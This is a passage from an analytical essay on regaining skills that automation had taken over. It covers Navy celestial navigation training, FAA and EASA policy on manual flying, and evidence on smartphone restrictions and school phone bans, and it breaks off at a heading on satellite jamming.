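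Many other crews ignored the rule. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students in his courses for navigators and assistant navigators whether they had ever completed a day's work in celestial navigation, and fewer than half said yes. The rule requires one every day, so the share of ships that fully complied must have been much lower. Most students admitted that celestial work was the first thing they dropped when administrative duties piled up. O'Donnell's count was informal and he wants more celestial navigation, but sailors had little reason to tell their instructor that they had skipped required work.

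So in the first decade of the return, the Navy restored teaching much more than practice, and even navigators who took the 26-hour course could not stay competent for long without taking sights at sea. O'Donnell and Stanton Chlaupek wanted captains to ask for the previous day's celestial checklist with the ship's noon reports, so that they would at least notice a missed day. They also wanted every ship that crosses the Atlantic or Pacific to do so without electronics.

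The Navy has since partly met them. It lengthened the Newport course for navigators and assistant navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to a July 2026 story from DVIDS. The course also covers radar, paper charts and electronic systems, so the two extra weeks are not all spent on celestial navigation. Students take noon sights with a sextant from the school's roof and visit a planetarium in Connecticut. An instructor credits the longer course with a 17 per cent rise in the pass rate for quartermasters, but the story doesn't include the underlying numbers or any measure of how well graduates navigate at sea.

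O'Donnell, who supervises the course, teaches the manual methods first so that a student will later look at the electronic chart and think "that doesn't look right". Students may need the skill for this more often than for a complete loss of GPS, because false signals can leave the display looking normal and ships already deploy to areas where they may encounter them. This approach is also close to what White wanted in 2016, except that students now learn to take sights as well as the theory.

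According to the same story, the commander of the surface force has ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean transits. The story gives no date for the order, but it probably came after January 2025, because O'Donnell and Stanton Chlaupek do not mention it in their article of that month, where it would have helped their case. Formally, the order requires less than the 2015 rule, which already required celestial navigation every day. It also requires less than they proposed, because a crew can take a few sights and still steer by GPS. Its advantage may be that an admiral has directly told captains to do something that many had neglected.

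There is little evidence that ships comply with the order. Photographs show sailors using sextants on one destroyer in the Atlantic in November 2025 (Licona, *USS Bainbridge (DDG 96) Navigation*, 2025), another there in February 2026 (DVIDS, *Watch standers aboard the USS Gonzalez (DDG 66)*, 2026) and a third near the Middle East that April (Department of War, *Taking Sight*, 2026). But sextants are photogenic, and none of the captions mentions the order or how often the crew practises. O'Donnell told DVIDS that graduates of the Newport course brag about navigating 3,000 miles without GPS, but he did not say how many had done it. His students' answers to his question are still the nearest thing to a public compliance figure. If the order dates from after January 2025, he asked most or all of the students before it existed.

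## Manual flying in rules and in daily airline practice, 2013 to 2026

To work for an airline, American pilots must by law have flown a set list of manoeuvres by hand in a simulator within the past two years, so they cannot neglect manual training as easily as a ship's navigator can skip a star sight. But the law covers only simulators. Regulators in the United States and Europe advise airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights too, and each airline decides how far to follow that advice.

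### What the law requires

The simulator requirement comes from the FAA's rule *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (November 2013). An advisory committee had recommended an overhaul of crew training in 2005, and the FAA published its proposal on 12 January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash. After Congress passed the 2010 Act, the FAA revised the proposal to include training in stalls and upsets. It later postponed most of the overhaul because it thought finishing everything would take too long, and kept the parts that dealt with rare but dangerous events. The crash probably determined which parts it kept.

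The part about hand flying is called extended envelope training, because it takes pilots towards the edges of the range in which an airliner normally flies. eCFR's *Pilots*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the requirements as they stood in July 2026. Pilots must complete these exercises in an advanced full-motion simulator for each type of aircraft they fly:

| Exercise | What the pilot practises | Repeat at least every |
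|---|---|---|
| Slow flight by hand | Handling the aircraft just above the speed of the stall warning | 24 months |
| Loss of reliable airspeed, by hand | Recognising false readings and keeping control | 24 months |
| Instrument departure and arrival by hand | Flying out of and into an airport without the autopilot | 24 months |
| Upset recovery | Returning from an extreme attitude or speed | 24 months |
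| Full stall, and stick pusher if fitted | Recovering with an instructor's guidance | 24 months |
| Bounced landing | Recovering after the aircraft bounces off the runway | 36 months |

Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, ten years after the Colgan crash. An airline that is short of simulators can ask the FAA to approve another method for up to 12 months at a time. The FAA also added two hours of classroom work on stalls and upsets to a pilot's initial training on an aircraft, and half an hour to refresher courses.

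The FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. It also discussed the November 2001 crash of American Airlines flight 587, in which training may have done harm. The first officer reacted to another aircraft's wake with such large rudder movements that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's training programme could have given him an exaggerated idea of what a wake does. The 2013 rule requires simulator instructors to learn the limits of the devices they teach in, which seems sensible when pilots practise manoeuvres that few of them have flown in a real airliner.

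American law requires very little hand flying on ordinary flights. Pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the aircraft's manual and the FAA allow it, and an airliner reaches that height in well under a minute.

Regulators made no binding change to the rules on hand flying in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The FAA last amended its training requirement in June 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) changes how European authorities classify simulators, mostly from April 2028. Under the new system, most simulators used for manual flying need controls whose resistance changes with flight conditions, which should make practice more realistic. The regulation does not cover hand flying on passenger flights. Canada's 2015 circular on manual flying and a 2023 bulletin from a Brazilian safety group are advisory.

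### What regulators advise

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA told airlines in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when the workload was low and the airspace did not require an autopilot.

The FAA went considerably further in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), advising that an airline's policy should "permit and encourage" pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially whole flights. Pilots should practise with the flight director off as well as on. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA also warned against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and adopted its advisers'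 objection to monthly quotas.

The FAA repeated most of this in an advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which follows up a recommendation in the 2013 report on cockpit automation. The circular also addresses a problem Casner's team had suspected, that airlines rehearse the same familiar failures. The FAA warns that pilots know many standard hand-flown exercises so well that these may not reveal their real skill. It suggests less predictable ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. It also notes that in accident reports, manual flying errors during unusual events often come from weak cognitive skills. So by 2022 the official advice agreed fairly well with the experiments, but the circular is not legally binding.

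The European regulator, EASA, is more reserved than the FAA. It issued its bulletin in April 2013 and revised it in June 2025 as *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). EASA encourages airlines to include hand flying in their training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the FAA, in its circular, suggests extensive manual flight in normal operations, and it asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise. EASA also concluded that the safety concern did not warrant a mandatory directive.

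### The Inspector General's audit

The NTSB doubted that voluntary alerts worked. Between March 2014 and November 2015, government auditors examined what happened after the 2013 alert. They randomly chose nine of 81 American airlines, interviewed managers at all nine and pilots at eight, and reviewed training plans.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) concluded that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, or whether the alert had made any difference. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their crews used the autopilot.

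Training records were no more helpful, because none of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of an error. A pilot could therefore pass regular checks with little hand flying.

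The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed, and replied that the new exercises in the 2013 rule already dealt with the matter. The Inspector General's office left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew those exercises would be enough. The objection was fair, because completing six exercises every two or three years does not show how well a pilot would fly a year after doing them.

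### What airlines allow and what pilots do

Airline policies vary widely. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Two of the nine American airlines in the audit discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

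Training policies differed too. One airline in the audit emphasised hand flying for first officers, who usually have less experience, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots training on its new A350 would fly by hand in their first simulator session, before using the automation.

The largest survey of pilots, the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) from the airlines' trade association, IATA, had 5,650 respondents, 56 per cent of them captains. Many reported very limited opportunities to fly by hand, because of regulations or their airline's policy. Only 36 per cent said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

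RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) gives the survey answers from Latin America and the Caribbean. RASG-PA is a regional safety group under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Of the respondents, 62 per cent said their airline did not allow unrestricted manual flying, but 70 per cent said it allowed manual flying within specific limits. When the survey asked about recent hand flying, 28 per cent of the answers were "take-off and landing only", 22 per cent were approaches, 14 per cent were climb and descent, and 1 per cent were high-altitude cruise. The percentages for all the options for this question add up to 100, so they are probably shares of answers, not of pilots.

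RASG-PA has a little recorded flight data, which is better evidence than pilots' recollections. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Five minutes is about 4 per cent of a two-hour flight, so the FAA officials' estimate of 90 per cent automation may well have been too low.

In 2025 a training consultancy, International Development of Technology, reported on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers). Only 17 per cent, about four airlines, confined manual flying training to the simulator, and all the European airlines said they used ordinary flights as well. Yet respondents commented that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying on ordinary flights. Airlines that answer such a survey probably take more interest in manual flying than those that don't, yet 30 per cent of those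 surveyed admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Most wanted more practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about making any of it mandatory.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main North American pilots' union, also wants more practice. Ewing's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* reports that its first vice president, Wendy Morse, called on pilots to "go back to our roots" and hand-fly regularly throughout their careers. Morse is a captain on the Boeing 787, a long-haul aircraft, and long-haul pilots were the less precise group in the German experiments. The union is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, which gives it an interest in stressing what human pilots contribute. That is no reason to dismiss the call, but airlines set the policies on hand flying.

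### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Many airlines run software that searches recorded flight data for deviations, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. This flight-data monitoring helps an airline find problems before they cause accidents, but it also discourages practice, because a pilot flying by hand is more likely to deviate. IATA found that some airlines dealt with deviations so strictly that pilots avoided hand flying for fear of discipline. Respondents to the 2025 survey described the same fear, and one said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they need it more.

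RASG-PA suggests that airlines accept more variation from crews who are practising, until their flying improves. IATA wants airlines to monitor manual flying without punishing pilots. EASA proposes using the monitoring data to weigh the benefits of hand flying against its drawbacks. This comparison is likely to understate the benefits, because the software records each deviation that practice causes but cannot record an accident that a pilot avoids years later thanks to that practice.

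Airspace rules remove other opportunities for hand flying. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet above or below each other, half the earlier minimum, and airlines have to use the autopilot to keep them apart. Pilots can so practise hand flying at cruising height only in a simulator, and IATA's respondents said they seldom did. The Air France 447 crew lost control at such a height. The American rule now requires practice with false airspeed readings but does not specify an altitude.

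At lower altitudes, airlines increasingly fly precise satellite-guided routes that rely on automation. By early 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 of them, and the Inspector General's office expected pilots to keep getting fewer chances to practise flying by hand. Airlines also carry extra pilots on very long flights to take turns at the controls, so each pilot gets fewer takeoffs and landings.

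Even where the rules and the airline allow hand flying, the captain may prefer not to. Pilots in IATA's survey identified bad weather, poor visibility, fatigue and traffic as the main threats, and many flights involve at least one of them. A captain who lets the first officer hand-fly may have to explain a deviation afterwards, but will rarely have to justify leaving the autopilot on. The FAA advises leaving the decision to the captain, which is reasonable because nobody else knows the conditions as well, but this probably results in less practice than the FAA wants.

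### The risk to passengers

There is a serious case against practising manual flying with passengers aboard. EASA credits automation with more precise flying, fewer errors and a lower workload, which leaves the crew more attention for monitoring. When a pilot switches it off to practise, the passengers on that flight lose some of this protection. The practice helps only if the automation fails on a later flight, probably with other passengers aboard. Even a small added risk is hard to justify if a simulator can maintain the skill.

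Sunjoo Advani, who presented the 2025 survey, doubts that a simulator can do this alone. He calls simulators fantastic tools but very forgiving, because they lack real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise, and he thinks pilots gain confidence mainly on real flights. Even if pilots avoid practising with passengers aboard, they still have to fly manually when an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, often in worse conditions than a captain would choose for practice. In a European survey of 151 respondents, reported in AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013), 68 per cent thought that the tasks pilots face after such a disconnection could be beyond their capabilities.

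RASG-PA quotes a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes as finding that flying skill returned to as much as 75 per cent of proficiency after five minutes of practice, and takes this as a reason to practise on ordinary flights. The finding could equally support short, frequent simulator sessions, since a rusty pilot would recover quickly there too. But a pilot may not have five minutes in an emergency, and the Colgan crew had 27 seconds.

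Neither EASA's bulletin nor the FAA's 2017 alert quantifies the risk of practising or of not practising, so the agencies' disagreement is mostly one of judgement. Hand flying in clear weather and light traffic with a rested crew seems a reasonable compromise. But such practice mostly prepares pilots for easy conditions, and they would still need the simulator for hard ones.

### Whether flying has improved

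No published outcome data show that the rules and alerts have made pilots better at hand flying or prevented accidents. IATA reported in 2020 that the rate of accidents involving loss of control in flight had fallen, though loss of control was still the leading cause of fatal accidents. The report came about a year after the American compliance date, too soon for the new training to explain much of a worldwide decline. Newer generations of airliners also have lower fatal accident rates, which could account for part of the decline. In the same report, IATA said its accident data showed an increase in manual handling errors.

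The new training's effect on accidents would be hard to detect even if it worked well. The FAA's 11 accidents over 22 years amount to one every two years. At that rate, American airlines would have had about four between March 2019 and late 2026 without the training, and about two if it prevented half of them. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and aircraft, traffic and other training have also changed.

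Measurements of everyday flying could give an answer sooner, but few are public. Advani described an analysis at one airline outside Europe, which found that 25 to 30 per cent of pilots began to use a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad, and he gave no earlier figure for comparison. Experts continue to warn of decline. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group found many pilots deficient in basic hand flying. Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, said much the same in "Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills" (*The New Indian Express*, October 2026).

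Airlines with flight-data monitoring probably already have much of the data for a better study. They could count the minutes each pilot flew by hand over several months, then compare how precisely the pilots flew once the autopilot was off. The most convincing test would follow the same pilots before and after their airline changed its policy.

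## The movement against smartphones, 2017 to 2026

Unlike a pilot who wants to fly by hand, a person who wants to put away a smartphone doesn't need an airline's permission, yet few people do it and fewer keep it up. Over about ten years, people who disliked smartphones went from acting alone to acting together. At first, some bought simpler phones for themselves. Then parents agreed with other parents to delay their children's first smartphone, and governments passed laws to limit pupils' access to phones. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's countries had such laws by 2026.

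Supporters of the movement talk more about attention, sleep and time with friends than about lost skills. Most campaigners want children to stop using smartphones, whereas the Navy and the aviation regulators wanted people to regain manual skills.

### Simple phones and parents' pacts

A New York start-up began shipping the Light Phone in 2017. It was the size of a credit card and could only make and receive calls. Later models added text messages and turn-by-turn directions, so people who bought one to get away from smartphones could still rely on a device for navigation.

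Logan Lane, a high school student in Brooklyn, started the Luddite Club, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The teenagers met every week without their phones to read, draw and talk, and several switched to flip phones. Newspapers gave the club a lot of attention for its size.

Parents had a harder problem, because a child without a phone may miss what her friends arrange on theirs. In 2017 parents in Texas started Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the child's school year have signed it. Smartphone Free Childhood, a British campaign with a similar pact, grew out of a WhatsApp group that two mothers set up in early 2024.

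Very few people refuse smartphones compared with the number who use them. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 90 per cent of American adults own a smartphone and that the average user spends 4.6 hours a day on it. The other 10 per cent includes people who can't afford one or never wanted one, so deliberate refusers must be a small part of it. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) reports that ownership among Americans aged 13 to 18 rose from 67 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2021.

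Many more people use smartphones reluctantly than refuse to use them. Half of American smartphone users, and four in five of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much. Habit partly explains why more of them don't give up their phones, but an experiment with college students points to another reason.

### The price of quitting alone

In the summer of 2023, the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American students three questions about deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much she would need if the other participating students at her university were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or need to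 be paid, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including her own.

The answers could have real consequences. For the first question, the researchers said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated her price could therefore miss a payment she would have accepted. The researchers also promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university.

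| Four weeks without the platform | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The student quits when the researchers are paying others to quit | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These averages imply that being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for the average user than being on a campus where nobody has it. The $79 is the sum of the $24 she would pay to have everyone, including herself, off TikTok and the $55 she would need to be paid to quit alone. She stays on TikTok because quitting alone would leave her $55 worse off. Bursztyn's team calls this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer did not exist.

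The evidence is weaker for Instagram, where only 46 per cent of users would pay anything for a collective shutdown, compared with 60 per cent of TikTok's. However, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, reports that just 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many students want a month without TikTok but don't want it shut down permanently.

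The sample may also have over-represented people who were tired of social media, since only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Some members of the team have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, among users who wished Instagram did not exist, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40 per cent of the equivalent TikTok users.

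The experiment helps to explain why Wait Until 8th waits for ten signatures. A child whose parent acts first suffers something like the $55 loss, but may lose very little if the rest of the class's parents act too. The middle row of the table also suggests why pacts are fragile. When the researchers were paying others to quit, the average student still wanted $39 to join them, so each member of a pact would be tempted to slip back. That figure probably overstates the temptation, because students could expect some of the others to stay on. Parents can enforce a pact better than students can, since they usually buy the phone, but they can't control what families outside the pact do.

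Bursztyn's team ran the same experiment with map apps and found no trap. Students put a high value on keeping the apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. Map apps have taken over the skill of finding one's way much more clearly than TikTok or Instagram has taken over any skill, but only 5 per cent of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps.

### From pacts to bans

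Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the movement's best-known argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He blames smartphones for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, arguing that they reduce children's sleep and time with friends and break up their attention. He asks parents and schools to agree on four norms: no smartphone before high school, no social media before 16, no phones at school, and more unsupervised play. The norms are meant to work because many families adopt them at once.

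Schools had begun to restrict phones well before the book. France passed a national ban for younger pupils in 2018. Of the 1,341 English state secondary schools that University of Birmingham researchers listed for a study that began recruiting in 2022, 1,245 (93 per cent) already barred pupils from using phones for recreation during the school day. Florida passed the first statewide American law in 2023. The same year UNESCO, the UN education agency, recommended a global ban on smartphones in schools.

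Laws then spread quickly. By November 2026, at least 40 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones during the school day (Barshay 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Almost two dozen states had passed laws banning phones from the first bell to the last (Figlio and Özek 2026). Other states' laws apply only during lessons. South Korea restricted phones in elementary and middle schools in 2026 (Engadget, *A study shows that cellphone bans didn't improve US students' test scores*).

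Enforcement differs even more than the laws do. Many schools tell pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags, which relies mostly on pupils' self-restraint. Nearly 5,000 American schools use fabric pouches made by Yondr. The pouches lock magnetically when pupils arrive and stay locked until they leave, so pupils have no access to their phones during the school day.

Australia went furthest. Since December 2025, its law has required social media companies, rather than parents or children, to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. This applies the $24 option to a whole age group, except that the children did not choose it. By late 2025, nine American states had also passed laws regulating social media for minors, ranging from parental permission requirements to limits on algorithmic feeds.

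Adults support these restrictions much more than teenagers do. In a Pew survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Five things to know about largest cellphone ban study* (2026), 74 per cent of American adults supported banning phones in class for middle and high school pupils. Only 41 per cent of teenagers agreed, and 73 per cent opposed all-day bans, according to Pew figures in My Houston Majic's *Cell Phone Bans Haven't Improved Test Scores*. The college students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok were older than these teenagers and were choosing for themselves.

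### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo's team tested what happens when adults lose the internet on their phones but can still call and text. The team recruited American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, and randomly assigned 467 of them to two groups. One group agreed to install an app that blocked mobile internet for the first two weeks. The other agreed to do so for the next two weeks, so it served as a control during the first two. Everyone could still use the internet on a computer.

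In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Measured in standard deviations of individuals' changes, mental health improved by 0.57, general well-being by 0.46 and sustained attention by 0.24. The control group showed no significant change until its own turn came, when it improved by similar amounts. Participants rated their own mental health and well-being, but took an objective five-minute test of attention, pressing a key whenever a picture of a city appeared and holding back when they saw a mountain.

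Of the 467 people who had agreed to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, 266 set up the block and only 119, about a quarter, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Yet 83 per cent had said they were motivated to use their phones less. The group as a whole benefited, even counting people who gave up early, and those who complied benefited somewhat more. But if three quarters of willing, paid volunteers can't do without mobile internet for two weeks, few people are likely to give it up on their own.

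Some of the paper's comparisons sound stronger than they are. It describes the effect on depression as larger than that of antidepressants. Antidepressant trials usually compare patients with others taking a placebo, whereas these participants knew what they had given up and probably expected to feel better, as Castelo and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three measures. About half of the control group improved on each measure without doing anything. If the measures were independent, about 86 per cent of that group would have improved on at least one by chance.

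The first group's well-being and mental health were still above their starting levels two weeks after the block ended. Screen time had risen again to 265 minutes, so the group had kept about a third of the reduction. A smaller change may be easier to sustain. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some participants were told to give up their smartphones for a week and others to use them for an hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and steadier in the group that had only cut down.

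### What school bans changed

Most of Castelo's volunteers could not keep up their break alone, but a school can enforce one. In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (2025), Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues at Birmingham compared 20 English secondary schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them at least at some times or in some places. They surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 and measured well-being on a scale from 14 to 70. After adjustment, pupils at the restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from about 2 points worse to 1 point better. The team considered 3 points the smallest important difference, so these policies look unlikely to bring a worthwhile benefit.

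Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but there was no clear difference over the whole day. They may have made up the time at home. The study also mostly tested weak bans, since 16 of the 20 restrictive schools only required pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags. And because the researchers compared different schools at one time, they couldn't tell whether a school's policy had changed anything.

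Figlio and Özek followed schools before and after a ban in one of the ten largest US school districts, in Florida, which required pupils to keep phones silenced and out of sight all day. Every school there had the ban, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily beforehand with schools where they had used them less. If the ban worked, the schools with heavier use should have improved more. This method probably understates the effect, since pupils at the other schools also had to put their phones away.

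Test scores rose by 0.6 percentile points more in the heavy-use schools overall, and the difference reached 1.1 points by the spring of the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, and the drop might account for nearly half of the gain in scores in middle and high schools. But enforcing the ban led to more suspensions. In the first year they rose by 12 per cent, and in-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30 per cent. These increases mostly faded in the second year.

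Allcott and colleagues used national data to compare schools that adopted Yondr pouches with similar schools that did not. Phone use clearly fell, and teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons dropped from 61 per cent to 13. But average test scores hardly changed over three years, and neither did attendance, online bullying or pupils' own reports of their attention in class. Well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 above its starting level. This later gain is the most encouraging result from any of the school studies, but it is based only on schools that adopted pouches early, because the others had not used them long enough.

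The most recent study, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, November 2026), followed 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools and compared their progress from autumn to spring. In schools with locked pouches, pupils gained about 0.01 standard deviations more per year in maths and reading. The table converts the three American results into percentile points for an average pupil, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

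| Study | Kind of ban | Gain in test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek | Phones silenced and out of sight, one Florida district | 0.6 points |
| Allcott and colleagues | Locked pouches, national | Close to zero, and at most about 0.3 points |
| Burland and colleagues | Locked pouches, national | About 0.35 points a year |

Burland's team equates its result with one or two extra weeks of teaching a year. Barshay calls the effect "teeny-tiny" and points out that education researchers consider even effects ten times as large to be quite small. Thomas Kane, who co-wrote the study, told her that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per pupil. Both points are fair, since a very small benefit can be worth having if it is cheap enough.

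The case for pouches depends on whether the gains accumulate from year to year. If pupils kept a gain of 0.01 standard deviations from each year, they would be 0.03 ahead after three years, and their average lead over the period would be 0.02. Allcott and colleagues can rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008, so the two studies disagree, although their first-year results are nearly the same. One possible explanation is that pupils lose some of the gain each summer, which a comparison of autumn with spring scores would miss. The studies also used different tests, and Allcott's team had only school averages. A few more years of data should help settle the question.

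Results from other countries are just as mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite studies that found better test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, and no academic effect in Sweden. In Norway, bans in middle schools were followed by better grades for girls, less bullying and fewer consultations about mental health. *Disconnect To Reconnect*, a study of Dutch secondary schools, found that full-day bans did not improve well-being or reduce bullying more than bans during lessons alone, and that pupils under full-day bans felt less connected to their teachers.

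### The dispute over harm

Most of the case against smartphones rests on two trends that occurred together, teenagers getting smartphones and their mental health getting worse. Figlio and Özek cite figures showing that depression rates among American adolescents nearly doubled, from 8.1 per cent in 2009 to 15.9 per cent in 2019. International test scores were also flat or falling before the pandemic.

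Critics object that trends like these cannot identify the cause. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, think it plausible that phones harm adolescents, for instance by displacing sleep, but call the evidence for a causal link weak. Most studies compare whole populations or look at individuals only once. Unhappiness may lead a teenager to spend more time on her phone, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. Goodyear's team found that pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse mental health, sleep and behaviour, but its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

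Researchers often agree on the size of the correlations between phone use and harm but disagree about whether they matter. A weak correlation averaged over many people could mean either that phones do little harm to anyone or that they do serious harm to a few people and none to most.

Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, but their results have been mixed. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* reports that several found less depression and anxiety among people who abstained, while one found lower well-being and more loneliness. Castelo's trial is good evidence that constant mobile internet makes some adults feel worse, at least those who already want to use it less, but it doesn't show that phones caused the rise in depression among 14-year-olds.

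The academic argument has a similar gap. Burland and colleagues mention other possible causes of the long fall in American test scores, including educational software and weaker pressure on schools over test results. If removing phones raises scores a little, phones probably lowered them a little, but a school ban doesn't cover most of the hours when pupils use them. Even advocates of further restrictions concede that too little is known about phone use outside school, according to *Phone bans improve learning, study finds* (The Lens, 2026).

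Parents and schools can justify putting phones away without proving that phones harm mental health. A school may reasonably want pupils to look at the teacher, for example. But national age limits need stronger evidence than a classroom rule does, because they take social media away from many children who use it without obvious trouble.

### Whether anyone regained an ability

Sustained attention is the best candidate for an ability that people regained. Within two weeks, Castelo's volunteers improved on the attention test by an amount the researchers compared to being ten years younger. That is fast for a skill rebuilt through practice, so the volunteers may simply have been less distracted or less tired. More sleep and time offline helped explain their better mood, but none of the mechanisms the researchers tested explained the gain in attention. In American schools with phone pouches,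 pupils reported no improvement in attention in class.

None of these studies tested the skills that phones have most obviously taken over, such as finding the way in a strange town, remembering telephone numbers or doing sums without a calculator. Reading and maths scores are a poor substitute, since phones mostly distract pupils from those subjects rather than doing the work for them. Many pupils have also had a smartphone since childhood, so their problem is closer to never having learned a skill than to having lost it, and locking their phones in pouches does not teach them skills such as map reading.

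Using smartphones less can still give people time to practise other skills. While their mobile internet was off, Castelo's participants spent more time meeting people, exercising, reading and pursuing hobbies. Some may have got better at conversation or at reading a long book, but nobody measured this. So far the movement has mainly reduced exposure to smartphones, whereas the Navy resumed some teaching of the sextant while its ships kept steering by GPS.

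### Action without a disaster

No crash or collision set off the movement against smartphones, and the research came late. When Figlio and Özek published their first results in October 2025, Figlio told Chalkbeat that policy was moving far ahead of the evidence, which was "largely people's hunches" (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025). Alberto Carvalho, the Los Angeles schools superintendent, summed up the mood: "Knowing what we know, something must be done."

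Haidt's book probably sped up the campaign but can't have started it, because Florida's law and most of the English schools' rules came first. The psychologist Jean Twenge had already made the argument in *The Atlantic* in 2017, when she asked whether smartphones had destroyed a generation, but few American legislators acted on it at the time.

Teachers had a more immediate reason to act, because they saw pupils distracted by phones in every lesson, whereas a pilot's fading skill stays hidden until the automation fails. In a national survey, 72 per cent of American high school teachers called distraction by phones a major problem in their classrooms. Frightening statistics about depression then made this familiar nuisance seem like a public health problem, and Florida's legislators cited mental health and cyberbullying in their bill.

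Bans were also easy to adopt. They cost schools little, nobody had to relearn anything, and the students who had to give up their phones were mostly too young to vote. Legislators and parents could support a ban and keep their own phones. The FAA, by contrast, had struggled to make airlines pay for training when no accident clearly showed the need for it.

Support for school phone bans could weaken if voters expected large gains in test scores, since the best estimates of the bans' effect on scores are close to zero. The bans may last anyway, because teachers at schools that use phone pouches report far fewer phones in class and are more satisfied with their schools' policies.

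## Satellite jamming and the retraining of merchant crews, 2022 to 2026

Merchant shipping had clearer evidence of a problem than the schools did. The US Navy brought back star sights because it expected to lose GPS in a future war, but by 2026 civilian crews were losing it every day. The satellites kept working, but armed forces jammed their signals over particular stretches of sea, mostly to throw drones and missiles off course, and nearby ships lost their positions too.

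### How jamming and spoofing work

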